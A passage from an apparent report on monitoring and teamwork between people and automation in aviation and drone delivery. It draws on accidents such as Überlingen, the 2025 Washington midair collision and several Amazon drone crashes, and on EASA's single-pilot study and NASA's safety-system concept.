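The pilot also has to know which mode the automation is in and what it will do in that mode. The indications may be scattered across the flight deck, and some are missing altogether. When Turkish Airlines flight 1951 approached Amsterdam in 2009, a failed radio altimeter caused the automation to change mode unexpectedly. While the crew were working through the landing checklist and trying to make sense of contradictory indications about the speedbrakes, their airspeed fell below its target. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing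 nine people.

There is some evidence that pilots can learn this way of monitoring. Billman, Corry and colleagues (2025), in *Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation*, gave 38 airline pilots an online tutorial and tested them before and at least two days after. Their average score on multiple-choice questions rose from 53.9% to 80.0%, and 37 of the 38 improved. But no comparison group took both tests without the tutorial, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The researchers also did not test the pilots in a simulator, so it is unknown whether the tutorial would help them notice more problems in flight.

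A control-room display could support the cycle by showing the pilot the expected charge beside the actual charge, such as "55%, expected 62%". The expected figure should come from the plan made before take-off. If the software kept revising it to match the battery's actual use, the gap would disappear and the pilot would have no reason to ask a question.

### Crew practices for a distributed team

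Crew resource management has several ways of making checks a duty. The table lists possible equivalents for a remote pilot, onboard software and a traffic service provider.

| Practice | In a two-pilot cockpit | In the distributed team |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned monitoring duties | The pilot monitoring has a written list of things to watch | The pilot watches the energy margin, the software watches the motors and track, and the provider watches the distance to other aircraft |
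| Callouts | "1,000 feet to go" | At each waypoint, the software displays the charge and the charge in the plan |
| Challenge and response | "Landing gear?" "Down, three green" | The provider asks for the route version; the software reads it from the flight computer, and the pilot confirms it |
| Rules for speaking up | The pilot monitoring must call "unstable" if the approach is outside its limits at a set height | Any of the three can request a hold, and must do so if the drone is more than an agreed distance off its route |

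**Assigned duties** have to be specific. Many airlines have renamed the "pilot not flying" the "monitoring pilot". Dismukes and Berman call this a good first step, but also want airlines to spell out what that pilot must watch and how. A working group's guide, published by the Flight Safety Foundation, recommends protecting monitoring from interruptions and teaching pilots which parts of a flight carry the most risk of a deviation. In a drone delivery, those parts would include the minute before release, a change of route and the descent to the pad. The operator could hold back routine messages at those times.

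Someone also needs to take over monitoring duties when the person responsible is busy. Airline pilots should tell each other when a task will take their attention off the flight path for some time. A remote pilot who has to spend two minutes on one drone could hand the others to a colleague, who would confirm taking over. If no colleague is free, the software could at least stop further departures.

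Reminders help only if people look at them. Many airline pilots switch on the taxi light when they are cleared to land, to remind themselves later that they have clearance. Berman saw several pilots do this, but only one habitually looked at the switch at a fixed point in the approach. A yellow "check battery" flag on a drone's screen could fail in the same way. It would work better if the software accepted a take-off command only after the pilot had cleared the flag.

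Callouts are most useful when they include the size of the problem. Berman saw 11 approaches that were outside the airline's limits for speed, path or aircraft configuration. Eight crews continued past the last point where their rules required them to break off, and none of the monitoring pilots made a specific call such as "twenty knots fast". The airlines did not require such a call, but Dismukes and Berman suggest it could help a busy pilot correct the approach earlier. All eight aircraft were within limits before they landed, though one landed too far down the runway. For the drone, "30 watt-hours below plan, and falling further behind" would give the remote pilot more to act on than "energy low".

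**Challenge and response** works better when the answer contains a value. On one checklist, the answer "checked and on" was supposed to cover both the hydraulic gauges and the pump switches, but some pilots looked only at the switches. Dismukes and Berman propose a separate answer for each. For the drone, "route checked" could become "route version 6, received at 14:02". However, separate answers make the list longer, which gives people more items to miss.

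Software can also respond to a check without inspecting the item. Berman recorded 43 cases in which a pilot responded before inspecting the item, without inspecting it or with the wrong answer. A program makes a similar mistake if it reports "version 6" because it sent version 6 to the drone a minute ago. The transfer may have failed, so the program should read the version back from the drone's flight computer.

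**Rules for speaking up** address the reluctance to correct a colleague. First officers pointed out 12.1% of the deviations captains made while flying, and captains pointed out 27.9% of those first officers made. Berman could not tell whether first officers noticed less or kept quiet more often. In simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman cite, captains tended to give commands where first officers gave hints. Both most often explained their silence by saying the error seemed minor. Some captains make correction less awkward by saying something like "I expect I will make errors on this flight" at the start and asking the first officer to point them out.

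Members of a distributed team may never have met. Crews on their first flight together averaged 22.4 deviations, compared with 14.2 for other crews, although only eight crews were new to each other and the difference could be due to chance. Someone at a traffic service provider may hesitate to tell a customer's pilot that a drone is in the wrong place. A contract could let the provider request a hold without having to prove afterwards that it was necessary. Automated alerts avoid this reluctance, but designers still have to decide when the software will issue them and what it will do if nobody responds.

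Dismukes and Berman cite a proposal for raising a concern in four increasingly forceful steps: a question, an alert, a challenge and an emergency warning. The steps have to fit in the time available. Suppose a drone on an outdated route will cross a helicopter's path in 100 seconds. If the pilot and the drone need 50 seconds to respond, the provider must get the pilot's attention within the first 50.

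| Seconds from the start | The provider's step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Asks: "Is drone 14 on route version 6?" |
| 15 | Alerts: "Drone 14 is on version 5 and will cross a helicopter's path" |
| 30 | Challenges: "Hold drone 14 now" |
| 45 | Warns the helicopter's pilot and triggers an automatic hold that the drone's operator has agreed to in advance |

With 30 seconds between steps, the challenge would come after 60 seconds, too late for the pilot to stop the drone. A provider that discovers the problem with only 40 seconds left should go straight to the last step.

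### From a finding to an action

A colleague who speaks up may still be ignored. Mumaw and colleagues therefore distinguish between failing to call out a deviation and failing to intervene when nobody corrects it. Intervening can also be dangerous. As Flash Airlines flight 604 dived towards the sea in 2004, both pilots were trying to control it, and their actions conflicted. All 148 people aboard died. A team has to agree beforehand who can take over and how the other person will know.

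Suppose the traffic service provider sees a drone at 110 metres when its plan says 60. The operator's procedure could cover the following points.

- **Who is told.** The message goes to the pilot on duty for that drone, and to a named deputy if the pilot has not answered within ten seconds. If it went to a shared inbox, everyone there might assume that someone else was dealing with it.
- **In what form.** The message gives the aircraft, the observation, the expected value, the time left and the requested action: "Drone 14 at 110 metres, plan 60, helicopter crossing in 90 seconds, descend to 60."
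- **How the pilot answers.** The pilot repeats the action, "Drone 14 descending to 60", because "received" would not reveal a misheard number.
- **Who may intervene.** The pilot can command the drone. If no command arrives in time, the software can descend or hold within limits set before the flight. The provider cannot steer the drone but can ask other aircraft to stay away.
- **When the matter closes.** The provider keeps watching until the drone is at 60 metres, since the pilot may have sent the command to the wrong drone or the link may have failed.

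When one pilot hands over to another in a cockpit, the first says "you have control" and the second answers "I have control", so both know who is flying. Remote pilots could use the same words, but the software also has to be set to accept the right pilot's commands. The first pilot would offer control of the drone and briefly state its position, its energy margin and any unanswered question. The second would repeat the unanswered question and accept. The software would switch to the second pilot's commands and show the new name on both screens only after the second pilot accepted. If the connection failed before then, the first pilot would keep control.

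Unanswered questions are the easiest thing to lose in a handover. A pilot whose shift ends in five minutes may ask the fleet operator about an odd battery reading. Unless the procedure redirects the reply to the incoming pilot, it will go to someone who has already left.

### Volunteering and requesting information

When team members share information only when asked, the team depends on each person knowing what to ask. Researchers at Arizona State University studied this in experiments with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. A navigator planned the route, a pilot set the height and speed, and a photographer took pictures of ground targets. Each had information the others needed, and they communicated by text chat.

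One experiment compared three kinds of pilot, with ten teams for each: a computer program, an untrained volunteer and an experienced member of the research staff. Teams with the program scored about the same overall as teams with a volunteer, but took longer over each target. Both did worse than teams with the experienced pilot. The program could ask for what it needed, but it did not anticipate its teammates' needs in time, so its teams requested more information than they volunteered. The program was much less fluent than current language models, but a fluent program will have the same weakness unless someone designs it to work out what its teammates are missing.

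In a later experiment that added failures, 22 pairs of volunteers worked as navigator and photographer with what they believed was an AI pilot, though it was really a researcher following a script. Each team flew ten 40-minute missions over two sessions, and in nine of them the researchers introduced one display failure and one failure of the "AI" pilot. A display failure hid information such as height and speed, which a teammate could supply. The pilot's failures included asking the same question repeatedly, leaving a target before the photographer had finished, and adjusting the height for the wrong target.

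The researchers sorted the teams into high, medium and low performers, partly by how many failures each team overcame. They then counted how many times per minute team members volunteered information and how many times they requested it.

| Situation | High performers: volunteered / requested | Low performers: volunteered / requested |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 1.18 / 0.81 | 0.94 / 0.85 |
| Display failure | 1.59 / 1.22 | 1.42 / 1.35 |
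| Failure of the "AI" pilot | 2.04 / 1.63 | 1.50 / 1.39 |

The high performers volunteered more information as the failures became harder, while the low performers reacted similarly to both kinds of failure. The high performers also made more requests when the pilot failed, although the researchers had expected good teams to make fewer in a crisis because volunteering information saves the time of asking for it. The groups did not differ significantly in their total number of messages, so talking more does not explain the result.

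These figures do not prove that volunteering information caused the recoveries. The researchers designed the failures so that teams could overcome them only by communicating, and they classed teams as high performers based on recovery. A confused pilot also prompts more messages by asking more questions. Still, the result suggests that designers should not treat frequent questions as a sign of poor teamwork, and that software should be able to both volunteer information and ask questions. In the drone delivery, the software could volunteer that the headwind has doubled and ask the pilot whether the parcel is heavier than listed on the order.

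### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges signals with the other aircraft's equipment so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

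Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
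| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard. Someone in the Tupolev's cockpit pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but a colleague replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew had noticed the contradiction but had no agreed way to resolve it in half a minute.

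The controller did not know about the contradiction because TCAS did not send its commands to his screen. He could learn of them only from the pilots, and the Boeing's crew reported their command 23 seconds after receiving it. The Boeing's captain was at first flying the manoeuvre alone while his copilot was out of his seat, according to *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*, an analysis by RVS, a research group at Bielefeld University. The controller had also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, at two o'clock, when it was to their left, at ten o'clock. This may have made them think there was a third aircraft.

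The warning system at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe had alerted controllers there to the danger. The two crews were on Zurich's radio frequency, and one of the Karlsruhe controllers repeatedly tried to telephone Zurich. He could not get through because maintenance had taken Zurich's main telephone system out of service and the backup had a fault. Maintenance had also disabled the visual collision warning on the Zurich controller's screen. That controller was working at two positions while a colleague rested, and was busy with a late arrival at another airport.

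Any of these checks might have prevented the collision, but the maintenance had weakened two of them at once. Before similar maintenance, a drone operator could ask which warnings and connections will be unavailable, and who will still be able to notice and report a problem. It should test the backup line before switching off the main one. A traffic service provider that sees a danger in a neighbour's area also needs a way to warn the aircraft if the neighbour does not answer.

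International rules had not made clear whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the BFU found the rules on responding to TCAS commands ambiguous, and that national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted them differently. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, clarified its procedures. Pilots must follow a TCAS command to climb or descend even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must also tell the controller as soon as they can. The controller must then not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilots report that the conflict with the other aircraft is over.

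The rule exists because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If both had followed the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. Either plan would have moved them apart, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. Giving priority to TCAS also makes sense because it acts when the controller's separation has already failed, and it does not depend on a radio call.

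A drone team needs a similar rule wherever two agents can command the same aircraft. For example, if the avoidance software orders a descent while the remote pilot orders a climb, the drone could follow the software until the other aircraft has passed. Every operator in the area has to use the same rule, or two drones could again follow different plans. The software should also automatically report its manoeuvre to the pilot and the traffic service provider, so that they don't spend 23 seconds planning around a path the drone has already left.

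### A blocked radio call near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. A year later, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) approved 74 findings, as it announced in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

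The tower controller knew about both aircraft but had not told the jet's pilots about the helicopter. Shortly before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew to pass behind the jet, but they probably missed part of the instruction because their own radio transmission blocked it. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* lists the blocked call among the contributing factors. The crew replied that they had the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually. Their reply sounded cooperative but did not repeat the instruction or establish which aircraft they could see.

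The helicopter was also above the maximum height for its route. The NTSB's hearing considered errors in the Black Hawk's altimeters and what the Army had told its pilots about them, according to FLYING's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision* (2026). A crew unaware of such an error could believe they were within the limit. The collision-avoidance equipment on both aircraft also had limitations. The jet's TCAS, for example, does not command a climb or descent so close to the ground.

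AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) reports that the NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach path. According to AVweb, the weaknesses were visible in safety data long before the accident. The crews flying that night could not have fixed the problem because they had neither the data nor the power to move the route.

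A drone operator could miss a danger that builds slowly in the same way. Each remote pilot might see one close pass near a hospital helipad in a year and handle it well, while the traffic service provider's records contain forty. Somebody has to count them, send the total to a person who can change the route, and set a date for an answer. If the date passes without an answer, the operator could stop using that part of the route until one arrives.

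## Testing the arrangement and judging it in service

Once an operator has assigned the checks, set the alerts and written the rules for speaking up, it needs evidence that the team will catch a real problem. It makes sense to start with tests that cost little and can't hurt anyone, and to leave flights near the public until last.

### Four tests and their order

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
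|---|---|---|
| Simulation of the work | A procedure that fails even when everyone acts correctly; moments when tasks collide | How often real people would notice a problem |
| Formal proof | That a stated property holds in every situation in the model | That the model matches the operation, or that people will judge well |
| Trials with operators and hidden failures | Whether people notice, how fast, and what they do next | Rare misses, and the effect of months of routine |
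| Limited service | Problems that nobody thought of testing | Missed problems that leave no trace, and conditions outside the area served |

Each test exposes faults that would make the next one pointless if they weren't fixed first. In the simulated lost link over Dallas, aircraft came too close even though every agent followed the procedure, so the procedure had to be changed before it was worth testing with real pilots. The Collins proofs exposed rules missing from the software copilot. But neither simulation nor proof can predict whether a remote pilot in the sixth hour of a shift will notice that a drone's charge is seven percentage points below plan.

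To find that out, the operator has to hide failures in otherwise ordinary work. The participants should be the people who will do the job, in their real places and with the real message delays. They shouldn't know whether or when a failure will happen. Some failures should happen while the pilot is busy with another drone. The operator should also break the checks themselves, for example by freezing the charge reading or making the loader's scale show the previous parcel's weight.

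Software should also be tested with hidden failures. Adam Report (2025), a blog that copies American accident records, describes a test of the emergency landing that Amazon's delivery drones make when something gets in their way. Staff put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the delivery drone to make it descend. The delivery drone detected the other drone but hit the cart. After coming to rest, it unexpectedly climbed again, began to oscillate and crashed. The operator reported no mechanical failure. The test revealed two problems, the collision and the unplanned climb, without endangering a customer.

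An operator can continue such tests after service begins. For instance, it could put a worn battery with a false record in the charging rack and lock the drone so that it cannot take off if everyone misses the fault. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictional weapons among the real bags on screeners' displays.

Test results apply to the version tested. If the operator changes the software, the screen layout or the number of drones per pilot, it has to decide which trials to repeat.

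### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Hidden problems flagged ÷ all hidden problems | Counting flags that came too late to help |
| False alarm rate | Sound cases flagged ÷ all sound cases | Using a trial so full of failures that people expect one every few minutes |
| Time to notice | From the start of the problem until somebody recognises it | Leaving out the people who never noticed |
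| Time to act | From noticing until somebody gives the correcting command | Stopping the clock when somebody sends a message |
| Checks skipped under load | Checks missed or late ÷ checks due, for quiet and busy periods separately | Reporting one average for the whole shift |

In an invented trial, pilots face 40 hidden drone failures. They notice 36, a detection rate of 90%, but correct only 30 before the deadline. Whether the pilot noticed too late, acted too slowly or noticed nothing makes little difference to the other ten drones, so the rate that matters for safety is the 75% corrected in time. The designer still needs the separate figures, because an earlier alert could help a pilot who notices late but not one who knows about the problem and can't find the right command.

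An average can also hide a high rate of skipped checks in busy periods. Suppose 900 checks fall due in quiet periods and the team misses 18 (2%), while 100 fall due in busy periods and it misses 15 (15%). The overall rate of 3.3% looks tolerable, but a wrong route or a weak battery may be most likely to get through in busy periods.

### How little a perfect score proves

A trial with no misses only puts an upper limit on the true miss rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of catching all *n* independent failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit at 95% confidence, which is about 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large.

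| Hidden failures, none missed | Miss rate the trial still allows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

All ten assisted pilots in the NASA wildfire experiment caught the battery fault, but that result alone does not rule out a system in which a quarter of pilots would miss it.

Running 300 hidden failures at three per shift takes 100 shifts, and more per shift would teach the pilots to expect them. If ten pilots face 30 failures each, the trials are not fully independent, because a pilot with a blind spot will miss the same kind of failure repeatedly. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the table shows. The table also covers only the kinds of failure in the trial, so detecting 300 battery faults is not evidence that pilots would notice a crane.

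Whether a 1% miss rate is good enough depends on how often the problem occurs and how much the company flies. If one flight in 1,000 starts with a bad battery and the team misses 1% of them, one flight in 100,000 leaves with an undetected bad battery. A company with 100 flights a day would have one such flight about every three years. Amazon says its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day (Gil, 2026, *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*), and at that volume there would be one about every 17 days. A check that is adequate for a small service may therefore need to improve before the service grows.

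### Judging one pilot at the controls

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had to judge a proposal from manufacturers for *extended minimum-crew operations*, in which one pilot of an airliner flies alone during part of the cruise while the other sleeps. The manufacturers argued that existing automation, combined with new systems, procedures and training, could make this as safe as having both pilots at work. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to assess that claim. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents the findings.

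The researchers described how two pilots handle a long list of situations, such as a deviation from the target speed, a fuel leak or a sick passenger, and then worked out what would change in each if one pilot were asleep. Their evidence came from published research, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments, one in an Airbus A320 and one in an A350. The simulated absences lasted 150 minutes, including time for waking up and a briefing.

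| What the second pilot provides | Possible substitute | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the other pilot is ill or asleep | Sensors, or visits by cabin crew | No single instrument detects every form of incapacity, and cabin crew cannot watch constantly |
| Cross-checking actions and decisions | Software for predictable tasks, self-checks for the rest | No adequate replacement identified |
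| Immediate help in an emergency | Waking the resting pilot | Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes |

In a 1971 study that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice a colleague's simulated subtle incapacity, with an average of 90 seconds. Cabin crew visiting every 15 minutes would take seven and a half minutes on average to find an unconscious pilot, five times as long, and might not notice a confused one. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew at all. Falling asleep is also a danger. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

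Cross-checking was lost in one situation after another, and Rutten and colleagues repeatedly concluded that equal safety would require a system or procedure to do the second pilot's checking. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot working alone chose the wrong diversion airport. The error came to light only after the other pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. A program could have checked the runway length or the weather, but it would have needed the reason for the diversion to assess whether the airport suited a sick passenger.

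Some results favoured the manufacturers. Pilots in the fatigue experiment rated their workload while alone as comfortable or lower, and crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut a solo period short. However, the resting pilot was already awake and had been in the cockpit for less than three minutes when the fire began, so the experiment did not test a fire that wakes the pilot. Rutten and colleagues also warn that one of the experiments had few participants, so a finding of "no difference" might mean only that the experiment was too small to detect one.

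European guidance already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes during a two-pilot flight, so having one pilot alone at the controls is not completely new. The proposal would schedule this rest and make it about three times as long. Resting away from the cockpit adds a risk if the cabin suddenly loses pressure. At 35,000 feet people may have only 15 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the resting pilot would have to wake, understand the situation and put on a mask.

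The researchers concluded that an equal level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a narrower claim than saying the idea is unsafe. The manufacturers had not given them details of the systems for monitoring the pilot or supporting the briefings, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. They compared the two kinds of crew scenario by scenario and did not calculate an accident rate for either. Two-pilot crews also miss many of their own deviations, as Berman observed on his 60 flights, so it is hard to say how much checking a replacement would have to do. Still, a company that wants to remove a check should have to show what replaces it, and on the available evidence no company had done so.

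EASA accepted that the concept needed more research and new technology, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). EASA had said in its January 2025 safety plan that cockpits would have to change. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) mentions strong opposition from pilots' unions and reports that Airbus was expected to continue its own research.

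Pilots' unions welcomed the finding. The European Cockpit Association said the result "could not be clearer" and that the idea had stalled for now, FLYER reported. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, went further in a paper submitted to the International Civil Aviation Organization, doubting that anyone could ever manage the new risks to a tolerable level. The study doesn't support going that far, because it judged present cockpits and left room for better ones. Both sides have money at stake, the manufacturers in selling aircraft that need fewer pilots and the unions in their members' jobs. The missing system details would do more to settle the question than further statements from either side.

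### A crane that went up after the check

Delivery drones are already in service, and their accidents show what earlier tests missed. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports, an independent website that republishes NTSB records, has the investigators' account of the first collision (NTSB Reports, 2025) and a separate record for the second (NTSB Reports, 2025).

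| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site about 1.25 miles from Amazon's depot |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49 | It hits the crane |
| 09:56 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58 | It hits the crane |

The sky was clear and the wind calm. Both drones were flying at their planned height of about 200 feet, and the crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet. The flight data include the drones' position and height, but the factual reports do not include whether either drone's obstacle sensors detected the boom. The second drone's last data show it dropping from 200 feet to 60 in four seconds, and they end about 160 feet east of the crane. The drone had been flying east, so it was probably falling after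 the impact. Nobody was hurt, although a battery caught fire. The factual reports give no cause.

The crane operator felt the first drone hit, stopped work and was examining the damage when the second drone arrived. The reports don't mention anyone at the building site contacting Amazon in that time.

The morning scan was sound, but the crew relied on it for too long. Amazon's crews normally scanned again around midday, so an obstacle could stand for about five hours before anyone looked again. This crane went up within an hour or so of the scan. More frequent scans would shorten the gap, but workers can raise a mobile crane in half an hour, so one could still go up between scans. A report from the building site would have been quicker. The ground crew might also have asked about the crane during the scan, when it had been on site for almost an hour and a half, but it was still folded and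 not obstructing anything.

A simpler check could have saved the second drone, which took off more than seven minutes after the first drone's data stopped. The second drone had run its own flight checks 15 minutes before departure, but those could not reveal what had happened to the first. A rule that holds all departures on a route when a drone on it disappears would not have required anyone to know about the crane. At worst, it would delay some flights unnecessarily when a connection briefly failed.

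Amazon planned to resume flights in Arizona two days after the accident, according to FOX Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*.

### Drones that shut down in the air

A similar pair of accidents had happened ten months earlier at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. On 16 December 2024, a drone returning to its pad cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet and fell. Four minutes later another did the same at 183 feet. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg investigation published in Claims Journal, attributes the crashes to false readings from a *lidar*, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, which made the software treat the drones as already on the ground.

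Anyone watching could have seen that the drone was still in the air, but a fall from 217 feet takes about four seconds, too little time for a person to correct the error. The software needed to check the reading against another source before it cut the power. Amazon's previous model had two switches on its underside that closed when it touched the ground. According to a person familiar with the design, its software treated the drone as landed when two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed. With both switches open, one bad lidar reading would not have been enough to cut the power. Amazon denied that the switches would have prevented the crashes. It said it had reproduced their function in other ways and now used several sensor inputs.

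Reports disagree about whether it was raining. Bloomberg described light rain and wrote that a software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The probable cause, as copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, mentions only an incorrect altitude indication from a recent software update. Whether it rained matters for reproducing the fault, but the missing comparison would be dangerous whatever caused the lidar error.

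In both Tolleson and Pendleton, the second drone seems to have crashed for the same reason as the first. Drones with the same software or outdated map can fail in the same way, so a loss that staff cannot immediately explain is a reason to stop the others. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) argued that the Tolleson crashes pointed to a systemic problem.

### Accidents close to the customer

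The other known cases happened near homes. Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit (AAIU) studied two in Balbriggan, north of Dublin. Its *Final Report* (2024) covers a propeller blade that came off in July 2022, and its *Final Report* (2026) covers a collision during a descent in June 2023. The three American cases involved Amazon. FLYING described the cable strike in Waco, Texas, and its *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* (2026) describes the crash in Richardson, near Dallas. Gil reported the latest, in the Detroit suburb of Huntington Woods on 20 November 2026. The last column of the table is an inference from these accounts, not a finding by investigators.

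| Accident | What the aircraft sensed | What people saw or knew | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balbriggan, July 2022 | A motor failure after severe vibration, which triggered its parachute | The loose blade hit someone, causing a minor injury | Inspecting the propeller bolts for fatigue, or replacing them after a set number of flights |
| Balbriggan, June 2023 | The impact with a building, which triggered its parachute | The building stood near the delivery point | Comparing the descent path with a current map of buildings |
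| Waco, November 2025 | A problem after it clipped an internet cable, which led to an emergency landing | The cable ran near the customer's yard | Surveying the yard for cables before the first delivery |
| Richardson, February 2026 | Not yet public | A resident filmed the drone moving slowly towards an apartment building | Stopping sideways movement when the nearest surface is too close |
| Huntington Woods, November 2026 | Not yet public | The customer watched it climb into a fibre-optic cable and lose a propeller | Surveying the yard, as in Waco |

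In the Irish cases, the aircraft detected the damage and released their parachutes, but only after the blade had broken loose or the drone had hit the building. The parachutes were a useful last protection, but a parachute slows only the aircraft, not a blade that has broken off. Only a check on the bolt before departure could have protected the person below.

In the cable strikes, people on the ground had information that the drone operator could have used. The customer in Michigan had expected a truck and received a message that a drone would arrive in seven minutes. The operator could have used that message to ask whether any wires crossed the yard. Customers will sometimes answer carelessly or not at all, so the operator would still need its own survey, but a "yes" would be enough reason to send the truck. Amazon has since put the address on a no-drone list, but this protects only that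 house.

The drones in Waco and Huntington Woods descended and released their parcels, then hit the cables as they climbed. Climbing back along the path they had descended might have kept them clear, though wind can move both a drone and a cable. Until investigators publish the flight data, we cannot know whether the software failed to detect the cables, the software detected them too late, or the drones drifted into them.

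The NTSB did not investigate the Waco accident, which caused no injuries and only slight damage. An official classed it as a "non-action event". A year later, the same kind of obstacle brought down a drone weighing about 83 pounds in Michigan. The drone hit a garage and became tangled in power lines. Whatever Amazon changed after Waco did not prevent this crash, but with thousands of flights a day, one repetition doesn't show that the change was useless. The FAA is investigating the Michigan crash. The NTSB told Gil that it had not decided whether to investigate, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) reported that both agencies were investigating.

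Official findings also take time. AAIU's *Final Report 2024-011* (2024), on the broken bolt, appeared almost 28 months after the accident, and the report on the building collision took nearly three years. An operator with thousands of daily flights needs a faster way to find out what went wrong.

### NASA's in-time safety system

NASA has designed a concept for learning faster, the *In-time Aviation Safety Management System*. American airlines must already have a safety management system, an organised way of finding hazards and reducing risk, but much of the work is looking for trends over long periods. In *The Adaptable and Resilient Safety System*, Prinzel, Krois and colleagues present the in-time version as the next step in that process rather than a replacement. It would deal with known risks during flight, identify unknown ones quickly and pass the lessons to designers.

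The system would repeat three functions. It would *monitor* conditions, *assess* the data for risk, and *mitigate* the risk by acting or by telling someone else to act. Prinzel, Ellis and colleagues, in *Examining the Changing Roles and Responsibilities of Humans*, give examples of services that could supply the parts:

- **Aircraft:** detecting and avoiding obstacles or traffic, and planning for emergencies.
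- **Operator:** estimating the risk to people under the route, tracking the weather and collecting safety reports.
- **Airspace:** checking whether aircraft keep to their plans, and how dense the traffic is.
- **Shared infrastructure:** storing safety data and analysing flights after they land.

At Tolleson, such a system might have monitored the loss of the first drone, assessed which other flights would use the same route, and mitigated the risk by holding the second. With crane data from a specialist provider, it might have held the first as well. No single party had all this information. The contractor knew about the crane, Amazon had the routes, and the drones' data showed where contact had ended.

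Prinzel and colleagues describe four levels of automation. At the lowest level, software monitors and assesses, then alerts a person, who does all the mitigating. At the next, the software can act, with a person ready to take over. At higher levels the person supervises from further away, and at the top the software does everything. An operator could automate the hold on departures early, since a mistaken hold only causes delay, and leave the decision to resume to a person.

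Many parts of the arrangement already exist in conventional aviation. Airliners carry collision-avoidance and terrain-warning systems, airports have equipment that detects aircraft on the runway, and an American programme pools safety data from airlines and others for analysis. For the new kinds of flying, however, Prinzel and colleagues describe the complete partnership between people and automation "as envisioned" and write that its key enabling technology does not yet exist.

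Trials also suggest how information could overwhelm people. In NASA's early tests of traffic management for drones, missing details made it hard for crews to understand the situation. When more detail was available, crews needed it faster. In complex surroundings, there were too many messages to read, some terms were hard to interpret, and crews had to work out what numbers meant because units differed. Adding more data providers without agreeing on units and priorities would make this worse.

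Access to data is another obstacle. Prinzel and colleagues list data protection, cybersecurity and data sharing among the barriers to the system, along with the difficulty of certifying new kinds of automation. A delivery company may not want competitors to see its routes or near misses, and a building contractor has little reason to report a crane to a company it doesn't know. A regulator could require both to report, but someone would have to check that the reports were complete and up to date.

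### Starting where people accept more risk

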